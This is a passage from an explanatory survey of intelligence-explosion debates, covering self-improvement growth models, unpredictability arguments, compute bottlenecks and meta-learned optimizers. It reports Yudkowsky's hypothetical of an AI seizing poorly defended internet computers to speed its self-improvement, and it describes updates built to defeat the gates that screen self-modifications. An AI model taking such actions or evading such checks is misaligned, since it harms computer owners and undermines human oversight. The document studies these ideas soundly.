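That post also counts the chip industry as a self-improving system, so the industry's steady growth looks like evidence against Yudkowsky's view. He replies that the feedback was weak. He proposes measuring such feedback by changing the tools and seeing how much the output changes. In 2008 he guessed, without data from Intel, that if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, or somehow received computers from 2018, the 18-month doubling time would change by about a month. If he was roughly right, the industry's history provides little evidence about what strong feedback would do.

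To illustrate strong feedback, Yudkowsky imagines engineers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design. Chip speeds may have doubled every 18 calendar months, or with every 18 months of engineers' thinking time. Past data fit both possibilities because human engineers think at a constant speed. But if doubling depends on thinking time, the software engineers would take 18 calendar months for the first doubling, nine for the second, and four and a half for the third, with speeds approaching infinity at 36 months.

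He calls this set-up wildly unrealistic. It ignores the rising difficulty of each doubling and assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips. In the table's third row, each doubling takes 14% more research than the last, roughly what the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply. The fourth row also assumes that half of the original 18 months goes on factory work and experiments that faster thinking cannot shorten.

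| Months until chips are | 8 times faster | 32 times faster | 1,024 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers think at constant speed | 54 | 90 | 180 |
| Engineers speed up with their chips | 32 | 35 | 36 |
| Research also gets harder | 34 | 39 | 42 |
| Nine months per doubling also stay fixed | 44 | 65 | 111 |

Rising difficulty barely delays the explosion here, because the engineers speed up much faster than their work gets harder. The fixed nine months matter far more, because with them growth settles into a new exponential about twice as fast as the old one instead of approaching infinity. A forecaster who extended the old curve would still be badly wrong, and that is the more defensible part of Yudkowsky's argument. However, all three of the faster cases assume that doubling chip speed doubles the speed of thought and that thinking drives the research.

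Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system improving itself should either flatline or explode, with an explosion taking weeks or hours. A steady new exponential, or anything else in between, would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". He gave a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, as an example of flatlining. It can optimise itself once and become perhaps 50% faster, but then no further improvement is left to make. EURISKO, an early AI program, revised its own rules of thumb and even the rules for revising them, but soon ran out of improvements.

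The middle course in the table's last row requires only a delay that cannot shrink, not a fine balance, which weakens the claim that such a course is unlikely. Ord considers a similar path plausible in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. On that path, progress starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, and then follows a steeper exponential until it approaches some ceiling.

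Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test on today's small systems. If one stops improving, he can say it was too weak to continue, as he expected of early AI. A self-improvement loop that kept making moderate, regular gains long after people stopped helping would be better evidence against his view.

### Fast growth and sudden jumps

People discussing an explosion often conflate two claims. The first is that growth becomes faster than exponential but follows a predictable curve. For example, if each doubling takes half as long as the last, a forecaster who knows this rule can predict when every future doubling will happen. The second is that capability jumps when a system crosses some threshold, so earlier results give little warning.

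The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the first claim in 1985, with a model in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that such growth does not require chips to keep improving exponentially. If the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and the *n*th generation works *n*² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If the *n*th is only *n* times as fast, the total time grows without limit. The growth models of Davidson, Eth and others also belong to this group, and so does Chalmers's argument, because it proceeds by regular steps and needs no sudden leap. Christiano expects growth to accelerate but argues against a jump.

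In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes that measurements over a finite period cannot settle which curve growth is following without strong assumptions about the type of curve. He gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would overtake every exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. Other curves could look much the same for a while and then reach infinity in a finite time.

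Yudkowsky is the main advocate of jumps. He also expects very fast growth, but he doubts that anyone can describe a self-improving AI by solving growth equations. In 2008 he argued that its progress "will not be smooth". One reason is that a single insight, such as calculus, can make a wide range of problems much easier. Another is that general intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans suggests this, but only "lightly", because evolution had time to make many separate changes.

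His third mechanism is a sudden gain in resources. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes to itself that it has already identified. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the changes take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also runs on the extra machines, so it is more likely to lead to further improvements. The AI's earlier rate of progress would have given no sign of this change.

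A threshold can still be predictable. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. The team pulled out a control rod in stages, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Before the final pull, Fermi said the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time the level had grown about 16,000-fold.

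Because Fermi understood the physics, he could calculate which layer of uranium would take the pile past the threshold. Someone who only extended the earlier readings would have expected the neutron level to settle again. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and growth was slow only because a small share of them came after a delay. With the same multiplication factor and no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Predicting a threshold is therefore not enough to predict how fast growth will be beyond it, which also depends on the generation time.

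Yudkowsky accepts that nobody understands AI algorithms well enough for a calculation like Fermi's. He makes only "vague qualitative predictions", mainly that forecasts based on old curves will be too low. He doesn't predict when this will happen or how large the error will be.

### Models that cannot simply edit themselves

The memory example assumes an AI that can read its own program and replace the weak parts. That suits software written in separate pieces, but today's leading models get their abilities from training. Those abilities are spread across billions of weights, which nobody can yet read like source code, so a model cannot just find its memory routine and put in a better one. It can suggest a better training method, but using that method to produce a successor may take a long and expensive training run. This would be a serious objection if an explosion depended on direct self-editing.

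The usual reply is that the self-improvement loop can run through a laboratory's research. A model helps to invent, program and test a better training method, the laboratory uses it to train a successor, and the successor does the same work better. Good's argument already allowed for this, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and only needed it to design another machine. Chalmers argued in 2010 that if machine learning produced human-level AI, improving the learning algorithm and extending the learning process would soon take it further. But he noted that making a simulation of a human brain more accurate would not by itself make it more intelligent.

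In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson suggests that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI. A company with a model as good as these researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. The jump in labour would be enormous, though smaller if weaker models were already doing much of the work. Yudkowsky expects more from faster or larger minds than from extra copies, and most from better-designed minds. He points out that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

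Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer in 2025 that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. That is no longer true. Erdil also said that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder. That claim has held up better, since Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant in autumn 2026.

Running the loop through a laboratory also makes it slower. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares loops that take very different amounts of time to complete. An agent can redesign the program around its model in seconds, but improving pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else improves, because they change only a small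 part of what makes an AI good at research. The reply therefore supports the claim that AI researchers could break a trend set by human ones, but gives little support to Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours.

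## The view that the path cannot be known in advance

Hanson, Good and most of the growth modellers disagree about the shape of the curve, but they all assume it can be predicted. Other writers doubt this, citing the intelligence of the systems, a theorem about computer programs, or how little the existing evidence settles. People often conflate these arguments, but each rules out a different kind of forecast.

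### Foreseeing the acts of something smarter

In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge recalls trying to write a story about a being of amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story. Vinge (1993) generalized the point in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, arguing that once something smarter than people drives progress, "our models must be discarded" and forecasters face "an opaque wall across the future".

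Vinge still used the steady growth of computer hardware to predict superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and he expected much faster progress afterwards. In an email debate collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he claimed only that such progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He then ranked an extremely fast takeoff first among possible futures, followed by no takeoff at all because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson complained that this left no definite claim about speed to examine.

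In the same debate, Hal Finney discussed the popular comparison between people facing a superintelligence and insects facing people. Insects understand nothing about human society, he wrote, but butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. Their instincts are in effect a crude model of people that works for a few purposes. People might likewise get some simple things right about a superintelligence.

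Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's idea into a short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof needs a time limit, because someone with enough time could work through a chess program's calculations by hand. It also covers only specific decisions, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

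An observer can often predict where a process will end without predicting its steps. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving, because the friend knows the way and wants to get there.

Arbital makes the point more precise with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator assigns a probability to every move that IBM's champion program Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The spectator therefore has the same probabilities for both players' next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move the spectator thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength the spectator missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is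 probably a blunder.

Chess ratings can be used to forecast results without predicting moves. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. This works because both players have a record of past games. There is no comparable rating for the research problems that a self-improving AI has yet to solve. Knowing that a system is good at research and aims to improve itself therefore justifies expecting some improvement, but not any particular amount.

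Vinge's limit also applies to AI systems, so better AI forecasters would not remove it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a system designing a smarter successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The formal argument starts from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. He showed that if a property of what programs do holds for some programs but not others, no procedure can always finish and correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

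The standard proof, given in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), starts with a hypothetical checker that could tell whether any given program would ever score 90% on some test. For any program X, we can build a new program that first runs X and then, if X finishes, behaves like a program known to score 90%. The new program reaches 90% only if X finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

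The theorem also covers self-modifying programs, since an ordinary program can store code as data, change it and run it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) applies the theorem to systems that search through arbitrary programs for a better version of themselves. It adds that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem, though someone must still decide whether a version that is better at chess and worse at poker is an improvement.

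Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, studied an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. They constructed an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Every gate that always reaches a decision must therefore get some such update wrong. Adding randomness does not help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

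Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a similar result about forecasting. Given any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run the predictor and always output the other digit, so no predictor works for every sequence a program can generate. But each of those sequences has some predictor that gets it right, because the program that generates the sequence could serve as one.

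The theorem rules out a method that can predict every system, but particular systems may still be predictable. Nobody can write software that decides, for every program, whether it will crash. However, if one program crashed 300 times in its last million runs, its makers can expect roughly 250 to 350 crashes in the next million, provided that the program and its users stay much the same. This forecast covers only that program's total number of crashes, not whether a given run will crash.

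That proviso is harder to meet for a self-improving system, because each generation is a new program and there may be only a few generations to learn from. This difficulty is statistical, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on how serious it is.

Practical limits also make the theorem much less restrictive. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be reliable if it tests a fixed number of updates for a fixed time and judges them only by what happens within that time. An update cannot defeat such a gate by running the whole gate inside itself, because it would not finish in time. Schmidhuber similarly argued in *Goedel Machines* that Rice's infinite range of cases is irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Engineers can also avoid arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*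 that an AI built entirely from proven parts can have proven properties.

A process may be predictable at a coarse level even when the only way to learn its details is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld demonstrated this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* for some cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Forecasters of AI progress likewise want to predict a coarse quantity, such as an average score, rather than the value of every weight.

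The choice of score then matters. In another constructed example by Moser and colleagues, a system can initially solve 20 tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each update makes it fast on one task and unable to do another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. Someone who fitted a straight line to the first five scores would predict the next five perfectly but be wrong about whether the system was improving. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline.

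### Opposite futures that fit the same record

The third argument is about evidence, and would apply even if AI systems were simple and no smarter than people. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Underdetermination at the frontier* (2026), takes it from a workshop report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants' views clustered around two expectations, rapid progress to superintelligence and a plateau with AI still below human level in some important areas. The report concludes that it will be hard to use evidence to decide between them in advance, because each side can explain away awkward results. Optimists can blame a model's poor use of a mouse and keyboard on the software that connects it to the computer, and as models automate more research tasks, sceptics can say those were the easy ones.

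Philosophers call this underdetermination. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that no observation tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on background assumptions, and a scientist can always blame one of those if the prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the fault lay in Newton's theory.

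The comparison is less discouraging than it first looks, because astronomers could test each of Le Verrier's two proposals by looking for what it predicted, even though both were equally reasonable beforehand. The excuses in the AI debate can also be tested. For example, if poor connecting software is holding models back, better software should quickly improve their computer use.

A harder version of the problem involves numbers. AI research needs labour, from people or AI systems, and computing power for experiments. Economists often combine two such inputs, *L* and *K*, in a formula like

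research speed = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where a more negative *ρ* means that extra labour is a poorer substitute for missing compute. In the table, both inputs and the research speed start at 1.

| Change in inputs | Speed if *ρ* = −0.1 | Speed if *ρ* = −0.2 | Speed if *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute both double | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Labour doubles, compute fixed | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
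| Labour grows 1,000-fold, compute fixed | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited labour, compute fixed | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

Laboratories have mostly expanded staff and compute together, so all three values of *ρ* imply the same history. But they predict very different effects from a sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for *ρ* = −0.2, and quotes Epoch AI's admission that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter".

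The returns to research are almost as uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define them as a number *r* such that doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Using counts of published papers as the input, they got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges also included values below 1.

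They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's staff and compute. Their growth figures imply an *r* of about 0.96 if software efficiency triples each year and 1 if it grows 3.2-fold, and nobody knows the growth rate precisely enough to tell these cases apart. If compute stays fixed, a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine cuts all their estimates to a third, to below 1.

Better calculations would not make these estimates reliable, because the data are poor. Counts of language papers leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Company figures leave out academic research. The underlying model comes from work on economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. In the model, enough researchers could therefore make infinite progress in five minutes.

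### Experiments that could separate the models

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers should run experiments instead of analyzing the same records further. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they discover. Judging by the table, the budgets would have to differ a lot. Halving compute would leave research speed at 69% or 70% of normal for all three values of *ρ*, a difference too small to detect. Cutting compute a thousandfold would leave research speed at 1.8%, 1.0% or 0.5% of normal, depending on *ρ*, so the highest prediction would be more than three times the lowest.

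A second proposal is to test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, a shortage of compute would matter less. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) describes early work that suggests otherwise, because the algorithms that helped most at large scale were roughly those that took the most compute to find and check. A third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data, since a large share would make an explosion driven by software alone less likely.

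Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these experiments have limits. Testing a method at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford. Most models also treat AI progress as adding researchers, when the researchers may also be getting smarter. An experiment that varies only their number would miss that change, which matters because even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little.

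The underdetermination argument gives strong reason to doubt confident long-range forecasts made from today's records, but it only weakly supports the claim that nobody could ever do better. The most troubling problem it raises is timing. Rival curves still fit recent data, a system can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and elsiejang1 worries that decisive evidence will come too late for governments to prepare.

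The view that the path is unknowable is also the easiest to protect from evidence. It makes fewer definite predictions than the other views, and its supporters can cite every failed forecast as support and dismiss every successful one as short-range. Dated forecasts with stated margins of error would count against it if they proved accurate for several generations of models while AI took over most of the research.

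| View | Do small loops scale smoothly? | Do they level off? | Does laboratory progress speed up? | Do forecasts hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady curves | Yes, when plotted against total inputs | Mainly when inputs stop growing | Only as fast as inputs grow, including AI labour | Yes, if the forecaster also gets the inputs right |
| Ceilings | At first | Yes, until someone supplies new information or a better verifier | Somewhat, before friction and harder problems slow it | In the short run; later ones prove too high |
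| Compounding | Possibly, while feedback is weak | Weak systems do; strong enough ones keep going | Yes, eventually even with outside inputs fixed | Old trends prove too low; supporters disagree about whether a new curve or sudden jumps will follow |
| Unknowable | Some may, but this reveals little about larger systems | Some will, with no general way to tell which | It may or may not; existing records fit both | Sometimes for a particular system in the short run; not reliably beyond that |

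## Whether learned learning rules improve smoothly

Systems that learn a learning rule are the easiest way to test the four views, because researchers can rerun them so often. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used up to 1,000 training runs for a single chart in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, and found an abrupt change that no curve fitted to the smaller runs would have predicted.

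### A network that learns from its input

Their system is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It takes in a series of labeled images and learns to label the next one. Its weights stay fixed after meta-training, so it can learn a new task only from the examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. A language model does much the same when a user puts a few worked examples in a prompt.

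Meta-training needs many tasks, and Kirsch and colleagues made theirs from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels with a fixed random transformation and shuffled the ten labels, so the network might have to call every 3 a 7. The outer loop then repeats three steps:

1. It picks some tasks and draws a sequence of 100 images from each.
2. The transformer predicts each label after seeing the earlier images and their correct labels.
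3. The loop adds up the prediction errors and changes the weights to reduce them.

A network can reduce these errors by memorising the tasks, or by finding a general way to work out labels from examples. To tell which, Kirsch and colleagues compared its accuracy at the start and end of a sequence. With few tasks, the network memorised them all, so it labelled the first image correctly and further examples made no difference. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it faced, so its accuracy rose during the sequence, but only on tasks from meta-training. With even more tasks, its accuracy also rose during sequences from new tasks.

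This last ability extended to different kinds of image. After meta-training on digits, a network that saw 99 labelled pictures of clothing classified the next one correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for gradient descent, the standard method, using the same examples. On small colour photographs the network reached only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Two clusters of outcomes

In the main experiments, general learning needed at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. Kirsch and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer on various numbers of tasks, with 32 random seeds for each (a seed sets the network's starting weights), and recorded the final training loss. Almost every run fell into one of two groups. In the first, the networks memorised the tasks, and the loss rose with the number of tasks because more tasks are harder for a network of fixed size to memorise.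 In the second, which appeared at about 6,000 tasks, the networks learned to learn and reached a lower loss. With still more tasks, every run fell into the second group.

A forecaster who had seen only the runs with fewer tasks would have expected the loss to keep rising. Near 6,000 tasks, even a forecaster who knew about both groups could have given only the odds that a particular run would land in the better one. Averaging over seeds would have hidden this split, because the average loss falls gradually if the share of runs in the better group grows gradually, even though hardly any single run is close to the average.

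Critics often object that apparent jumps come from the choice of score, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about language models in 2023. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model's chance of getting each part right rises steadily. If only perfect answers count, the score is 0.6% when that chance is 60%, 11% when it is 80%, and 60% when it is 95%. A score that gave credit for each part would rise steadily.

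The objection doesn't account for the two clusters. Training loss already gives partial credit, because it depends on the probability the network gave the right label, not just on whether its best guess was right. Both clusters also appear at the same number of tasks, among runs that differ only in their seed. Any other score that ranked the runs in the same order could make the gap between the clusters look smaller but would not remove it.

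On the clothing images, the error on new tasks fell much more gradually, although the networks went through the same three stages.

Abrupt changes also happened within single training runs. In one run with about 65,000 tasks, the loss hardly moved for some 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Performance on new tasks got slightly worse during the plateau, so neither measure showed that a drop was coming. But the length of the plateau varied fairly regularly across runs. It shrank as a power law as the number of tasks in each training step grew, and it lengthened with the total number of tasks. Someone with several completed runs could therefore have estimated when the loss would drop in the next one.

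Kirsch and colleagues also removed the plateau altogether by using the same shuffling of labels in part of every training step. The network then moved smoothly from memorising to learning. Whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually therefore depended on the training data, which is evidence against such jumps being a fixed property of meta-learning.

The accuracy of these predictions also depends on which property of the network they use. Across the types of network that Kirsch and colleagues tried, the amount of memory available for storing what the network had learned from a sequence predicted performance much better than the number of weights, which scaling laws for language models often use.

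### Where the transition falls

Later experiments found the same shift with simpler problems. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues studied linear regression, where the network infers a straight-line relationship from noisy examples. When trained on too few tasks, the network behaved as if no other tasks existed, but it could handle new ones once the number of training tasks passed a threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) confirms the move from memorising to generalising in many versions of this problem and of another about drawing balls from urns. A forecaster can therefore expect such a transition, but still needs to know where it will occur.

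*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) comes closest to an answer. It proposes a critical number of tasks, above which a network never switches to memorising however long it trains. Below that number, a network may generalise for a while and memorise later. The time this takes grows roughly as

1 / (*K*\* − *K*)²,

where *K* is the number of tasks and *K*\* is the critical number, about 7,000 in these experiments. With 3,500 tasks, *K* is 3,500 short of the critical number. With 6,300 it is 700 short, so memorising takes 25 times as long, and with 6,930 it takes 2,500 times as long.

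A researcher could therefore predict a transition before reaching it, by measuring memorising times with a few thousand tasks and working out the number of tasks at which they would become infinite. A separate estimate, based on how much the networks memorised about individual tasks, gave a consistent value for this critical number. However, both estimates come from measurements in one setting, and nobody has derived the number from the size of the network or the nature of the tasks. Its closeness to the 6,000 that Kirsch and colleagues found is probably a coincidence.

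### VeLO and its re-evaluation

Learned optimizers have a more practical purpose, which is to replace the hand-written training rule. That rule is usually Adam, a 2014 formula that adapts the step size for each weight. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) meta-trained a neural network as an optimizer on random subsets of a pool of about 6,000 tasks. Larger subsets gave much better and more consistent results on tasks left out of meta-training.

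That result suggested training at a much larger scale. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, used about 4,000 TPU-months to train a single optimizer (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, estimate that this was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

VeLO's outer loop generated small training tasks by choosing a type of network, a dataset and other settings at random. Slightly altered copies of the optimizer each trained a network from start to finish. The loop then moved the optimizer's weights towards the alterations that gave the lowest final loss. The training runs were short at first and eventually reached 200,000 steps.

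Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster on all 83 test tasks than Adam with a step size tuned for each task. It was more than four times faster on about half the tasks and more than 16 times faster on 14% of them.

VeLO's developers reported that these gains did not extend far beyond the conditions of meta-training. VeLO fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million weights, and its meta-training had included few networks even a twentieth of that size. A language model with 8 billion weights trained unstably with VeLO and did worse than with an untuned standard optimizer. VeLO's results also got worse in absolute terms in runs of 200,000 steps or more, although on a network that predicts the properties of crystals, 46,000 steps of VeLO beat 184,000 steps of the usual optimizer.

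Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, then tested VeLO on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. They compared it with five standard optimizers on default settings, using a speed score where 1 means fastest on every task. For reducing error on the training data, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO scored 0.19. On new data, VeLO scored 0.71 and Adam scored 0.24. Rezk and colleagues suggest this was partly luck. Several networks trained for so long that they began to overfit, and VeLO's slower progress may have protected them.

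They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user must specify how many steps the run will last. On a task that involved predicting ad clicks, VeLO reached the target training error only when they entered three-quarters of the true number of steps. On a task involving molecules, it reached the target only when they entered the full number.

The re-evaluation covered only four tasks, and the results depend on the choice of comparison. VeLO ended with the lowest training loss on only one of the four, the molecule task, which in the original paper was the only one of six tasks from MLCommons where it lost to a tuned Adam. Even so, a general-purpose optimizer has to save enough compute on tasks unlike those it was trained on to make up for the compute used to train it, and the evidence for VeLO on such tasks was weak.

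### Cheaper optimizers and larger models

Later work relied more on better design than on scale. *Celo* (2025) reports that making VeLO's main network eight times wider, with the same short meta-training, raised its average score only from 0.90 to 0.96. Improving the design and training method gave much larger gains. But in *PyLO* (2025), μLO, an optimizer meta-trained with less compute, became unstable early in runs of 150,000 steps, probably because its meta-training runs were too short. VeLO stayed competitive with Adam in the same tests.

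Celo2, the optimizer of Moudgil and colleagues, was meta-trained for only 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training, and at least matched a well-tuned Adam. On an image task, it stayed stable for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than its longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final error in about half the steps.

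Celo2 carries over to much larger problems mainly because its learned rule doesn't set the step size. Every update is rescaled to a standard size, and the user chooses the step size, typically by trying several. This addresses the problem in the earlier example with one weight, where the tuned rule failed on a sharper curve because its steps were too large. Celo2 also uses a method for balancing updates from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. In this case, then, people made it possible for a learned rule to carry over by designing part of the optimizer by hand and leaving the step size to the user. Someone who had extrapolated from VeLO's failures would have been too pessimistic about learned optimizers in general.

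*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of long runs. Practice runs normally start from scratch, so meta-training spends too much time on the early steps. Huang and colleagues save the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before progress stalls or reverses, and start some later practice runs from that state. At first, the optimizer also imitates a hand-designed one, which keeps the harder practice stable.

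Their best version beat both Muon and the tuned version of Adam on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. With 1.3 billion weights, Muon did best. Extending the ranking from the two smaller models would therefore have predicted the wrong winner. Size may not be the only cause, because the largest model also trained on fewer tokens (short pieces of text) per weight, about 8 instead of 20.

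### Optimizers that train optimizers

Training a learned optimizer is an optimization problem, so in principle a learned optimizer can do it. In 2020, Metz and colleagues demonstrated this small case of recursion by using their finished optimizer to train new ones from scratch, which they compared to the first compiler that could compile itself. Their optimizer worked about as well as Adam for this, but the new optimizers got worse if training continued past 10,000 steps.

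Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, trained learned optimizers without using any hand-designed ones. They started with ten, each with random weights, and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. At first the optimizers learned slowly or not at all. After several days they matched Adam with a single step size for all tasks, and as they improved they trained each other faster. By the end of the ten-day run, on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam even when Adam used the best step size for each task.

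Progress accelerated for a while on constant hardware, as the compounding view predicts, but this is weak evidence for an explosion. The optimizers started out almost useless, so they had a lot of easy progress to make, and no optimizer can reduce the loss on a fixed set of tasks forever. People had written the selection procedure, and it never changed. The comparison with Adam was also made on the practice tasks, so it doesn't show whether Adam would have produced an equally good learned optimizer sooner.

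Metz and colleagues tried the loop at a larger scale with VeLO in 2022. When VeLO trained a new copy of its own design on about 4,000 machines, the loss fell at first, but training broke down after about 500 steps. VeLO did better at training the simpler design from 2020, which kept improving over three days and matched tuned Adam on more than half the test tasks. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet feasible, because training an optimizer differed too much from the tasks VeLO had been trained on.

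VeLO was a much stronger optimizer than its predecessor, but it could not train a successor of its own design, so Chalmers's proportionality thesis failed at the first step in this case. Newer optimizers may do better, but Huang and colleagues still use a version of Adam for their outer loop.

### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of rule, which sets how an agent changes its behaviour and predictions after each experience. People normally design these rules by hand. Earlier attempts to learn them gave promising results, but Jackson, Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the learned rules still did worse in environments not used in their meta-training.

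A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) made more progress with a rule called DiscoRL. A neural network replaces the hand-written rule, and a large population of agents uses it to learn, each in its own environment. The outer loop measures how well the agents do and calculates how to change the network to improve their performance.

The first version, Disco57, was meta-trained on 57 Atari games. It also worked in two collections of environments that were not in its meta-training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The team then added those collections to the meta-training to produce Disco103, which used 103 environments. They tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that performance rises with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience. The rule also works for agents with many more weights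 and much more data than those used in meta-training.

This supports the view that meta-learning improves steadily as its inputs grow. But the step from Disco57 to Disco103 not only added environments but added ones that were more demanding than the Atari games and different from them, so it does not show how much a further 46 environments would help, or whether more Atari games would have worked as well.

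### A scaling law with a proof

Most scaling laws are curves fitted to data rather than derived from theory. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) proves one for a particular method. Earlier theory had shown that meta-learning helps with new tasks, but the error it predicted on a new task did not depend on the amount of meta-training data, which contradicted what people saw in practice.

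The method learns a representation, which is a way of describing the inputs that is shared across all the tasks. For each candidate representation, it estimates how complex a model each task would need to make good predictions. It then picks the representation whose highest estimate is lowest. More meta-training data makes the estimates more accurate, which improves the choice.

The theorem says that, with high probability, the avoidable error on a new task is at most a constant times

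(*n* / ln *n*)^(−*β* + *c* / (ln *m*)^*γ*).

Here *n* is the number of examples of the new task, and *m* is the number of examples of each meta-training task. *β* is the best exponent that any representation in the chosen class could achieve, and *c* and *γ* are constants. As *m* grows, the second term shrinks, and the error falls faster as examples of the new task are added. The table uses *β* = 0.5, *n* = 1,000, and a value of 1 for every other constant.

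| Examples per meta-training task | Rate at which error falls (exponent) | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
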